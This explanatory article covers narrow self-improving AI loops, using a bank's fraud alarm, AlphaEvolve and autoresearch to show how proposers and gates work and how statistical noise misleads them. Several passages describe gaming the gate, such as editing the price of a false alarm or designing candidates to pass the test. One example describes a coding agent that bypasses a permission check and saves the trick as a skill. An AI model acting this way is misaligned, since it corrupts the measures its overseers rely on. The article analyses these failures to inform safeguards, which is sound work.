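# Narrow AI systems that tune and modify themselves: how the loops work, how they fail and what safeguards they need

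## What is a narrow self-improving system?

A narrow self-improving system is a computer program with one limited job that changes its own settings, instructions or code, tests each change, and keeps only the changes that pass. It repeats this cycle, called a narrow loop, for as long as its builders let it run. The builders decide beforehand which parts of the program may change and what counts as doing the job better. An email filter that adjusts its own strictness would be one such system.

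"Self-improving AI" covers much more than narrow systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers on the subject, which range from chatbots that revise a draft to agents that carry out AI research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system improves the means by which it makes later improvements, is at the far end of that range. In the strong sense, RSI means AI that designs its own successors. A program that adjusts one number every night is much simpler, and the practical questions are whether the changes it keeps are real improvements and who would notice if they were not.

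### The parts of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides a self-improvement loop into a solver that does the task, a proposer that generates changes to the solver, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The solver currently in use is called the incumbent, and a changed version that the gate has not yet adopted is called a candidate. The proposer can be as simple as a script that picks random numbers or as complex as a language model that reads about recent failures and rewrites the solver's code.

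The gate needs a set of test cases to run both the candidate and the incumbent on, and a score for each. The mechanism that turns the scores into a decision can vary. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists a reward model (a model that has learned to grade outputs), a regression test suite (a set of checks that what used to work still does) and an automated reviewer. Whatever its form, the gate must eventually return a yes or a no.

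The loop also records past attempts, their scores and the gate's decisions. In Gao and colleagues' formulation, the proposer uses this whole history to generate each candidate, so even a rejected candidate has some use because it rules out an option.

If the gate accepts the candidate, it replaces the incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. The next round starts from whichever version was kept. The simplest gate, called the greedy gate, accepts any candidate whose test score exceeds the incumbent's.

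A test score is only an estimate, though. Gao and colleagues write J for a version's average score over all the tasks it could meet, which nobody can observe directly, and Δ for the true gain:

Δ = J(candidate) − J(incumbent)

The gate's decision depends only on the test-case scores, so it can accept a candidate whose Δ is zero or negative, which is called a false acceptance. The mistake carries over into later rounds, because the next candidate has to beat only the weakened incumbent. Builders can set an error budget, which is the chance or share of false acceptances they will allow over the whole run. They can also provide for rollback, which restores an earlier version after the loop has adopted a change.

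### A fraud alarm

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model uses the details of each payment to give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. This bank's threshold is 0.80.

Scoring is separate from deciding what to do with the score. The example in scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* is estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, moving the threshold changes what the bank does about a payment but not the payment's suspicion score. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the threshold as a value that a human chooses rather than one learned in training, but in a narrow loop the proposer chooses it.

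Many loops also tune hyperparameters. Machine Learning Subwiki's *Hyperparameter* defines a hyperparameter as something that affects the result of learning but isn't one of the model's own parameters, the values it learns from data. A typical example is the number of examples a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. The bank would have to retrain the model to test a new value for a hyperparameter like this, whereas it can test a new threshold on scores it already has.

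At the present threshold the day looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest payments | 800 | 99,000 | 99,800 |
| Total | 960 | 99,040 | 100,000 |

The 800 honest payments that set off an alarm are false alarms, or false positives. The 40 frauds that went through are missed cases, or false negatives. The system catches 160 of 200 frauds (80%), but only 160 of its 960 alarms (16.7%) are right, and the rest stop honest customers. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but stops more honest customers, and raising it does the reverse.

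Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure for the bank because frauds are so rare. The bank's system makes 99,160 correct decisions out of 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.16%. A system that never raised an alarm would be right about all 99,800 honest payments and score 99.8%. A greedy gate that used accuracy would therefore accept a candidate that switched the alarm off. This is a small example of gaming the gate, which means raising the score that the gate uses without improving what the score is meant to measure.

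Suppose the bank measures results in money instead. Each fraud caught saves it €100, and each false alarm costs it €5 in staff time and annoyed customers. The present threshold is then worth 160 × 100 − 800 × 5 = €12,000 a day, while an alarm that never goes off is worth nothing.

### One round

The proposer starts from the record of earlier rounds. The gate rejected a threshold of 0.60 because it raised too many false alarms and one of 0.90 because it missed too much fraud. Among recent payments with known outcomes, many of the missed frauds had suspicion scores just under 0.80, so the proposer generates a candidate with the threshold at 0.75.

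The test runs both versions on held-out data, meaning cases that the proposer has not seen and cannot learn from. This guards against overfitting, because a setting can suit the quirks of one batch of payments so closely that it does worse on the next. A test on the original batch would not reveal the problem. For the same reason, scikit-learn's documentation warns against training a model and tuning its threshold on the same data. The bank therefore needs three separate sets of past payments: one to train the model, one for the proposer to study, and one that only the gate uses.

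Say the held-out pile has the same make-up as an ordinary day, and the incumbent does on it what it does every day.

| | Incumbent (0.80) | Candidate (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) |
| False alarms | 800 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Value per day | €12,000 | €12,250 |

A greedy gate accepts the change because 12,250 is more than 12,000. The system moves the threshold to 0.75 and records the old value in case the bank wants to roll back. The next candidate has to score higher than the new threshold does. The gate does not check whether ten extra frauds out of 200 might be luck.

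The candidate also stops 150 more honest customers a day than the incumbent. Had the bank priced a false alarm at €8, the incumbent would be worth €9,600 and the candidate €9,400, and the gate would have rejected the candidate on the same test. The decision flips at a price of about €6.67. Whoever sets that price largely decides which way the threshold drifts over the coming months, so it matters a great deal whether the loop can change it.

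### Better answers, kept changes and better procedures

People use "self-improvement" for three things that a fraud alarm could do, and only one of them is what happened in the round above.

A system can improve a single answer without improving itself. Suppose a fraud-detection system flags a payment made at two in the morning because it is unsure about it, then checks the cardholder's earlier purchases and withdraws the alarm. It has made a better decision about that payment, but the system itself hasn't changed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate the temporary working state that a system builds up during a task from its lasting configuration, which consists of the model's learned parameters and the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. They count only changes to the configuration as self-improvement.

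Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 is a kept change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent adaptation, in contrast to local improvement, which ends with the episode. A kept change affects every payment from then on, so a bad one keeps causing damage.

The system could also change the procedure that makes later changes. Suppose the proposer has always moved the threshold in steps of 0.05, and the system now replaces that rule with one that chooses the step size by analyzing the missed frauds. The switch doesn't immediately change the decision on any payment, but it affects the quality of the candidates in later rounds. Gong and colleagues reserve the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates.

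A system can make and keep many changes without changing the procedure that produces them. A fraud alarm, for example, can move its threshold a thousand times by the same rule. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to the robot's training data is a repair. The rule that selects which failed grasps need correcting is part of the learning procedure, and the paper calls whoever or whatever revises that rule the improver. Similarly, a robot that practises its grip under a fixed penalty for letting things slip gets better at gripping, but the practice never revises the penalty. A search that revises the penalty changes how the robot learns.

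Luo and colleagues also describe the evidence needed to show that a procedure has improved. J(P) is how well a learner performs after procedure P has trained it. The new procedure P′ is better if J(P′) > J(P) when both start from identical learners and use the same resources. For the bank, this would mean taking two copies of the alarm at 0.80, running twenty rounds on each, one with the old step rule and one with the new, and comparing where they end up. A rising daily value in a single copy doesn't show that the new rule is better, because the old rule might have done as well.

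If an engineer writes a better improvement procedure for a system, that is not recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong RSI by whether the improvement mechanism itself has improved. Luo and colleagues also require that what the system has retained from earlier repairs makes this mechanism better, and that the better mechanism then helps produce its own next improvement.

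Writers disagree about what makes self-improvement recursive. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an undated blog essay, Schmid says a system becomes recursive when it raises the standard by which it judges later rounds, as long as it still cannot cheat the test. Chen and colleagues' definition of "open-ended" self-improvement accommodates both views, because it includes changes to both the criteria and the machinery of improvement.

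The two differ in what an outsider can check. After the bank's system adopts a new step rule, anyone can still check in euros whether the alarm has improved. If the system could edit the price of a false alarm, it could cut that price from €5 to €1, and the value of the original 0.80 threshold would rise from €12,000 to €15,200 a day even though the system treated every payment as before. Schmid has in mind a stricter test that is still honest, but a system allowed to edit the score could make either change.

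### What "narrow" means

A loop is narrow if it has one task, a fixed score, and a limited edit surface, which is the set of components the loop may change. The fraud alarm's task is to flag fraudulent payments. Its score is the sum in euros, at prices the bank sets, and its edit surface is a single number. The bank could widen the surface to include the model's hyperparameters, or even the code that prepares the payment data, and the loop would still be narrow as long as the task stayed the same and the loop could not change the scoring. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and they put nearly all of the work in their survey in this category.

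Designers of actual loops protect the score in much the same way. In *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), a detector of faked medical scans may edit its notes from past errors and its image-analysis tools, but it cannot write to the scoring code or the evaluation images. *Regimes* (2026) justifies such a rule on the grounds that an optimiser with access to its own measurements could change the standard it is judged by. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) generalises the rule for a research agent, which can edit whatever it might legitimately want to change, while anything that would let it change its own grade is kept in a part of the program that it cannot write to.

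These limits don't apply to the proposer. The bank could use a ten-line random search or a general language model, and either could change only one number. Pairing a general proposer with a narrow target is fairly common. Schmid describes autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a general AI agent edits the code that trains a model, lets the training run for a few minutes, and keeps the edit only if a single figure, the model's error on held-out text, falls.

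The choice of proposer still matters for safety. A random search finds a flaw in the test only by accident. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes how a proposer that can predict what the test will accept can design its candidates to pass the test and neglect the job they are meant to do.

Narrowness is also separate from human supervision. Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems along three dimensions: how long a change lasts, how much of the system can change, and how far the loop runs without outside intervention. A system can be high on one and low on another. The fraud alarm could reset its threshold every night for a year with no person involved, while a coding assistant that can edit its entire program might need an engineer to approve each line.

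## What can such a system change about itself, and what has this achieved?

So far the fraud alarm's loop can change only the threshold. The bank could also let it change the model's training settings, the data the model learns from, the surrounding code, or even the proposer and the gate. Letting the loop change more gives it more ways to improve, but changes to the deeper parts of the system usually take longer to test and are harder to undo.

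*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, compares methods on nine dimensions, including when updates happen and what feedback guides them. This section starts with the component that changes, because it largely determines how soon a mistake shows up and how hard it is to reverse. The table runs from the smallest edit surface to the largest and gives rough times for the invented bank.

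| What may change | Example in the fraud alarm | How soon the bank can measure it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or detection rule | Threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, or a new rule that flags first payments over €500 to a foreign shop | Minutes, on stored payments | Restore the old number or delete the rule |
| Hyperparameters | A different learning rate | Hours, after retraining | Reload the old model |
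| Training data and weights | Last month's confirmed frauds added to the training data | Hours, after retraining | Reload the old model, but removing one bad batch of data means training again |
| Prompts, memory and workflow | A note telling a reviewing language model that one petrol chain bills overnight | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text, which gets harder once other notes build on it |
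| Program code | New code for working out how much a card has spent in the past hour | Minutes for basic tests, hours if the model needs retraining | Restore the old version, unless the new one has altered stored data |
| Proposer | A new rule for choosing the size of threshold steps | Weeks, over many rounds | Restore the old rule, but the changes it led to remain |
| Gate | Price of a false alarm from €5 to €1 | Only with a measure from outside the loop | Restore the old gate, then retest everything the new one accepted |

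These times are for tests on past payments whose outcomes the bank already knows. Live results take longer, because the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder complains. Rollback also has limits that the last column doesn't show. Returning the threshold to 0.80 doesn't help the customers whose cards the alarm stopped at 0.75.

### Thresholds and detection rules

A new threshold is quick to test, but it only changes the cutoff in a fixed ranking. If the model ranks a fraudulent payment as less suspicious than 10,000 honest ones, no threshold can catch it without also blocking those 10,000. A rule can pick out the fraud by another feature, such as a first payment to a foreign shop, and a fraud analyst can still read the rule and object to it.

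Chen and colleagues describe SHARP, a trading system whose loop edits rules of this kind, in the form of a structured rubric that governs how a financial agent trades. SHARP restricts the loop to the rubric because markets are noisy. An agent may have a bad week because its logic is wrong or only because prices moved against it, and a loop that can freely rewrite the agent's instructions can't distinguish these causes. People can compare two versions of a rubric line by line and restore the earlier one.

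The rubric doesn't remove the noise, so SHARP's loop could still adopt a useless rule after a lucky week, but it does make that rule easier to find. Chen and colleagues think the same design would work well outside finance. Fraud detection has a similar problem with luck, since a few dozen frauds can decide whether a candidate looks better than the incumbent. But SHARP is a trading system, and the case for its rubric is an argument about design, so it's unclear how much a self-tuning fraud detector would gain.

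### Hyperparameters and Population Based Training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that tunes hyperparameters during training. It trains many copies of a model at the same time and moves good settings between them. The more obvious method is to train a model to the end, change the setting and train again, so trying ten settings takes ten training runs, one after another.

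Suppose the bank trains four copies of its fraud model that differ only in their learning rate, the hyperparameter that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. After an hour it tests all four on held-out payments:

| Copy | Learning rate | Value per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | €10,900 |
| B | 0.03 | €12,100 |
| C | 0.01 | €11,800 |
| D | 0.003 | €11,200 |

Copy A, the weakest, replaces its parameters and learning rate with B's, a step called "exploit". It then changes the copied learning rate by a random amount, for example from 0.03 to 0.024, a step called "explore". All four copies continue training, and the comparison repeats at intervals until the models stop improving.

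This process doesn't need a central controller. A copy may exploit and explore once it has trained long enough for its last change to have had an effect. The whole search takes about as long as a single training run, as *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out, but the bank would need enough hardware for four runs at once. Because the learning rate can change during training, the search can arrive at a schedule, such as a high rate early and a low one later.

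The same paper identifies a weakness in how the method selects copies. Good manual schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and lower it late. A copy that lowers its rate early tends to perform better at the next comparison, so its settings spread through the population even if keeping the rate high would have produced a better network by the end of training. Networks trained this way can therefore perform worse than those trained with a good manual schedule. The bank could reduce the problem by comparing copies less often, but the search would then take longer to drop bad settings.

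### Training data and weights

Retraining can change how the model ranks payments, which changing a threshold can't do. If the bank adds last month's confirmed frauds to the training data, the model may learn to recognize a new kind of fraud that it used to score near zero. A more autonomous loop could have the model label doubtful payments itself and learn from its own labels.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as slower but more stable than changes to the prompts and tools around it, with benefits that can spread across many tasks. A system called SIA can retrain a language model or rewrite the program around it, choosing between the two as it goes. Bhavsar reports in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, when classifying Chinese legal texts, SIA got stuck at 50% when it could change only the surrounding program and reached 70% once it could also train the model.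 However, both kinds of change were judged by the same fixed test, so the gains might not hold on anything the test leaves out.

A bank can easily undo a retraining if it has kept a copy of the old model. Removing the influence of one bad batch of data is harder, because a model doesn't store each batch separately, and the bank generally has to train again without it. The loop should also save copies during a run, not only at the end. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin on language models that trained on coding problems, with automatic checks on whether their answers were right. Performance rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost nothing, even though the checks were sound.

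### Prompts, memory and workflow

If the bank has a language model review each alarm before the bank stops a card, the loop could change the model's prompt, the notes it keeps from earlier cases, and the order in which it looks up the cardholder's purchases, device and location. Ren and colleagues call everything around the model the scaffold, and find that changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

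The evidence on prompts is encouraging. Bhavsar describes GEPA, a system in which a language model writes a short diagnosis of why an attempt failed and uses it to revise the prompt. GEPA matched a method that retrains the model on numerical rewards, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. A written diagnosis contains much more information than a score. The proposer can work out what to change from "The reviewer ignored the time zone", but not from a value of €11,900.

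Results for memory are weaker. Bhavsar also reports on CL-BENCH, a benchmark that runs the same sequence of tasks with a memory system switched on and then off, to separate the memory's contribution from the model's initial ability. Leaving earlier material in the model's input worked better than every dedicated memory product tested. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for "skills", which are reusable written procedures, usually with some code attached. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain.

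Some gains from rewriting the scaffold may also be narrower than they look. HarnessX improved results by 14.5% on average across five benchmarks, but Bhavsar notes that it was tested on the same tasks the loop had practised on. There is better evidence that LIFE-HARNESS makes changes that are useful in general. Its loop ran with one small model, and the resulting scaffold also helped seventeen other models not used in the search.

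Restoring an old prompt takes seconds, but memory is harder to clean up because later entries can depend on earlier ones. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check once and saves the trick as a general repair skill. Later tasks use the skill without retrieving the original case, so deleting that case doesn't stop the behaviour. In the bank, a note that "overnight petrol payments are normal" might be true of one chain, and a later summary could drop the chain's name. Chen and colleagues consider a corrupted skill in a shared library worse than a bad retraining because other systems may already have copied it.

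### Program code and AlphaEvolve

Code can express almost any change to how a program works. The bank's loop might rewrite the part that turns raw payments into the model's inputs, for instance by adding the amount spent on a card in the past hour. A language model can write thousands of such changes, so the main limit is whether a computer can score them.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system built around this kind of scoring. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a way of computing on encrypted data, lays out how it works:

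1. A programmer writes instructions for the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and combines them with instructions into a prompt.
3. Language models write changed versions. The 2025 system used a fast model, Gemini Flash, to generate many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more considered suggestions.
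4. The system compiles the new programs and the evaluator scores them.
5. Programs that are correct and score near the top go into the database, and the next round draws on them.

AlphaEvolve therefore has no single incumbent. Its database holds programs of different kinds, such as the best short program as well as the best long one. A greedy gate would discard a program that scores slightly below the leader, even if one more change would have made it the best. This mattered for one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The search procedure that found it was a program that AlphaEvolve had improved through 15 successive changes.

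The result most relevant to self-improvement concerns the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses as its proposer. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, and a small routine called a kernel splits each multiplication into blocks that the chip can handle. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which Google DeepMind reports made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

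The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of total time saved is

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

A kernel that is 23% faster (s = 1.23) saves about 18.7% of its own running time. For the total to fall by 1%, the kernel's share of that total, p, must be about 0.01 / 0.187, or roughly 5%. In a training run of 100 days, the kernel's time would have fallen from about 5.3 days to 4.3. Eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5 days. A second improvement of 23% would save about 0.8 of a day, because less of the kernel's time remains to be cut. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any loop that keeps improving one part of a larger system.

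A 1% saving is still valuable when the total cost is high. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and it had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it in 2025. It is a short piece of readable code, so engineers can understand it, predict what it will do and fix it.

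Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later results. The system reduced one kind of redundant write to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each is a share of something different, and 0.7% of all Google's computing may well be worth more than the other gains combined. The figures also come from the company that sells the product and from its customers.

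People still make most of the decisions around AlphaEvolve. They choose the problem, write the evaluator and decide whether to use the result. A proposed change to a chip's circuit also had to pass separate checks that the circuit still computed the right answers. InfoQ (2026) quotes JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, as saying, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

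AlphaEvolve is also a borderline case of self-improvement. Most of its programs do jobs unrelated to its own operation, and its rules for proposing and selecting programs stay the same from round to round. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes systems that evolve programs under fixed outer rules as precursors of recursive self-improvement. The Gemini kernel comes closer, because it speeds up the training of the models that propose AlphaEvolve's programs. But faster training is not the same as better proposals, and whether such gains compound is a separate question.

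### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which uses one graphics processor, lets an agent change only one file, the script that trains a small language model, according to the blog techntrek (2026). The agent may not change the code that loads the data or measures the result, and it may not install new software.

In *Autoresearch*, the developer programmerraja describes the steps in a round. The agent reads a file of instructions written by a person, thinks of a change, such as giving the model ten layers, and edits the script. It then saves the edit in git, a tool that records every version of a program, and trains the model for five minutes. The edit stays if the score has improved. Otherwise, git restores the previous version, and the agent records the failure and tries something else.

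The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so better predictions give a lower score. Counting per byte keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into units, which would distort a score per unit. The fixed five minutes also keep the comparison fair in practice, because a larger model that learns more from each example but runs slowly has to make up for getting through fewer examples in that time.

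At this rate the loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy's run was slightly faster. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, so the gate kept about 3% of what the agent tried. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which cut its training time by 11%.

The 11% refers to "time to GPT-2", the time needed to train a model that scores as well on a set of standard tests as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes figures from January 2026, before the autoresearch run. OpenAI's original training took 168 hours and cost about $43,000, while the improved code reached a higher score in 3.04 hours for about $73. Better hardware explains part of the difference, and many of the latest improvements to the code came from another public project that competes on training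 speed. Autoresearch's 11% improvement is more impressive because people had already worked on the code a great deal, though it is small next to the roughly 600-fold fall in cost over seven years.

The test on the larger model is the most useful part of the evidence. A five-minute experiment could favour changes that help only at the start of training, much as Population Based Training can favour learning rates that help early on. It could also favour changes that suit only a very small model. An 11% gain on a model that, according to Bhavsar, was twice as deep suggests that neither problem was severe. The 20 changes saved an average of about 0.6% each, and several could have been useless or slightly harmful while the others made up for them. The test also doesn't show how much a simple random search would have found with the same 700 experiments.

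METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counts both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve's faster kernels as anecdotes about AI's contribution to AI research. That seems fair. The speed-ups are real cases in which a loop found something useful, but they don't show how often such loops succeed.

### The proposer and the gate

In autoresearch, the loop never edits the language model that suggests changes or the rules for keeping or discarding them. Some research systems do let the loop edit the part that suggests changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes Hyperagents, which evolves two programs together: an agent that does the task and a second agent that tries to improve the first. The loop can also edit the second agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, similarly rewrites its own code, keeping an archive of its modified versions and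 developing later ones from them.

The bank would need many rounds to tell whether a new step rule was better, because one good candidate could be luck. If the bank restored the old rule after two months, the threshold would stay where the new rule had moved it, so the bank might also have to go back through the changes accepted in that time.

Changing a gate can be legitimate, because fraudsters change their methods and last year's test set may no longer resemble this year's payments. Chen and colleagues observe that most self-improving agents rely on a test that is supposed to stay valid however much the agent improves. Their research system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the evaluator together with the agents. But scores from before and after such a change don't measure the same thing, so a rising score no longer shows that the agent has improved. The bank could avoid this problem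 by having its own staff replace the test set and then running both the incumbent and the next candidate on the new one.

### Which kinds are common

Chen and colleagues' count of research papers gives a rough picture:

| What the papers study | Papers | Share of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement during use: revised answers, prompts, tools, memory, and some updates to the model | 393 | 31% |
| Training on data or rewards that the system generates itself | 340 | 27% |
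| Evaluators: how to build, test and improve them | 318 | 25% |
| Automated research, including systems like AlphaEvolve | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

The categories don't exactly match the edit surface. The largest one includes systems that only revise a single answer and keep nothing afterwards. Many of the 318 papers on evaluators study how to make a judge more reliable for other people's loops, rather than systems that rewrite their own gates. The share for evaluators also depends partly on how Chen and colleagues searched, because they added 379 papers in a second search aimed at topics the first had covered poorly, including evaluators.

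More usefully, they found that when an agent changes its scaffold, it almost always changes one component at a time in a protected environment and tests the result against a fixed benchmark. Loops that run without human review and also modify their own evaluators are rare. The pattern looks similar in Bhavsar's much smaller list of ten methods, where seven work against a fixed measure within a set budget and only one is fully open-ended.

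Both counts leave out most of the simplest loops. Chen and colleagues searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 on topics such as self-modifying agents and automated research. A bank that lets a script adjust its alarm threshold every night has little reason to write a paper about it, and even less reason to call the script self-improving. Threshold tuning could therefore be the most common kind of narrow loop in daily use and still hardly appear in either list.

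## Why is it not enough to keep whatever scores higher?

The greedy gate doesn't allow for luck, so it adopts some candidates that only happened to suit the test cases. If it also reuses the same cases each round, the loop gradually adapts to them, and the score can rise while the system gets no better at its job.

### Luck in a single test

The threshold of 0.75 passed its test by catching ten more frauds than 0.80. Its extra false alarms cost €750 a day, so the change saves money only on days when it catches at least eight more frauds. Suppose its true average is only seven more a day, which loses the bank €50. If frauds arrive independently, it will still catch at least eight more on the test day about 40% of the time, and the greedy gate will accept the change.

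A test with more frauds in it is less noisy, but still too noisy. Suppose the bank retrains its model and compares the new version with the current one on 1,000 labelled payments, counting correct decisions. The bank selects the payments so that half are fraudulent, because an ordinary thousand would contain only about two frauds. The two versions agree on 900 payments, so those don't affect which version scores higher. On each of the other 100, exactly one version is right.

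Suppose the candidate is truly one percentage point worse. On average, it will win 45 of the 100 disagreements and lose 55. The number of wins varies between test sets, like the number of heads in 100 flips of a slightly biased coin, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. The candidate needs at least 51 wins to pass, which is a little over one standard deviation above its average, and it gets them about 13.5% of the time.

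If the bank tries ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.1346)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

So if every candidate in the batch is worse than what the bank already has, the bank still has a 76% chance of adopting one. This assumes that each candidate's luck is independent. Candidates that resemble each other tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the figure. The gate also has about an 18% chance of rejecting a candidate that is truly one point better.

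Bad candidates are common, at least when language models write them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 cases that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the current instruction.

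More test cases reduce the problem, though halving the noise takes four times as many. On 10,000 payments with 1,000 disagreements, the candidate that is one point worse would pass less than 0.1% of the time. But *PACE* (2026) argues that a larger test set only delays the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing as long as the loop runs.

### Why the best score is too high

Many loops generate several candidates at once and keep the one with the highest score. Each score combines the candidate's true quality with luck, so choosing the highest favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The winning score therefore tends to overestimate the candidate's quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

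In the bank's test, luck moves the measured difference between the two versions by about one percentage point in either direction. The luckiest of ten independent candidates will, on average, score about 1.5 points above its true value. If all ten are one point worse than the incumbent, the best will appear about half a point better, and the bank would record a small gain when it had suffered a loss.

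Real differences between candidates make the winner's score more informative. Hu and Tang write s for the spread in the candidates' true effects and e for the noise that differs from one candidate to the next. In their simplest model, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

If the true effects vary by half a point and the noise is one point, only 20% of the lead is real. Hu and Tang measured this share at between 1% and 51% with tests of 16 cases.

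### Using the same test again

The errors described so far would occur even if the bank collected new test payments for every round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from a problem that arises only when test cases are reused and later candidates depend on how earlier ones did on those cases. This can happen even if the proposer sees only the gate's yes or no decisions and never the cases themselves.

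Suppose the test set contains 200 payments on which the incumbent does no better than chance, because nothing in their details separates fraud from honest payments. The proposer suggests a rule that reverses the alarm's decision on payments like these if the reference number ends in 00 to 04. The next rule covers 05 to 09, and so on up to 99, for a total of twenty rules with about ten test payments each. Reference numbers have nothing to do with fraud, so on new payments none of these rules makes any difference on average.

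On the test set, each rule corrects some decisions and spoils others, and the greedy gate keeps a rule if it corrects more than it spoils. About 38% of rules pass, so the loop keeps seven or eight of the twenty. Together they add about 25 correct decisions, or 2.5 percentage points, to the score. If each round used new payments, the gate would keep just as many useless rules, but the next test would show no gain from them. On a reused test set, the false gain stays in the score, and a proposer guided by it may write more rules about reference numbers.

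*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a counting argument to limit how much can leak this way. A run of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and each history can lead the proposer to a different candidate. Twenty answers therefore allow about a million candidates. If each candidate, fixed in advance, has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score, the argument can no longer rule out that the loop has found a candidate with such a score. This is a worst case, since an ordinary proposer isn't trying to exploit every answer.

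Reporting a full score on a hidden test reveals more about the test than a yes or no would. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest for AI systems, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting even though competitors had never seen the tasks.

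Reuse can also make the gate too strict. If 1.5 points of an incumbent's score come from luck, a candidate that is truly one point better will usually look half a point worse, unless it benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, though they didn't isolate it as a cause. Lock-in may protect the system from some bad changes, but it also keeps an incumbent that was chosen partly by chance.

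### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A gate can limit how much information each answer leaks. In Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the proposer may study the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, it releases only a one-bit confirmation. If they are far apart, the candidate has overfitted the training set, and Thresholdout releases the holdout average with enough noise added that no single holdout case has much influence on the answer.

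Suppose a new fraud model is right on 91% of the training payments and 90.8% of the holdout. Thresholdout confirms the proposer's 91% but doesn't reveal the 90.8%. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with n, the number of cases in the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted candidates it detects grows no faster than n². A proposer whose results mostly hold up can therefore ask a great many questions. But the guarantee covers the accuracy of the answers, not whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. A confirmation also hides any difference too small to count as a mismatch, which may include the one point the bank cares about.

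Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder stores the best score released so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell whether the submission fell just short or scored far worse.

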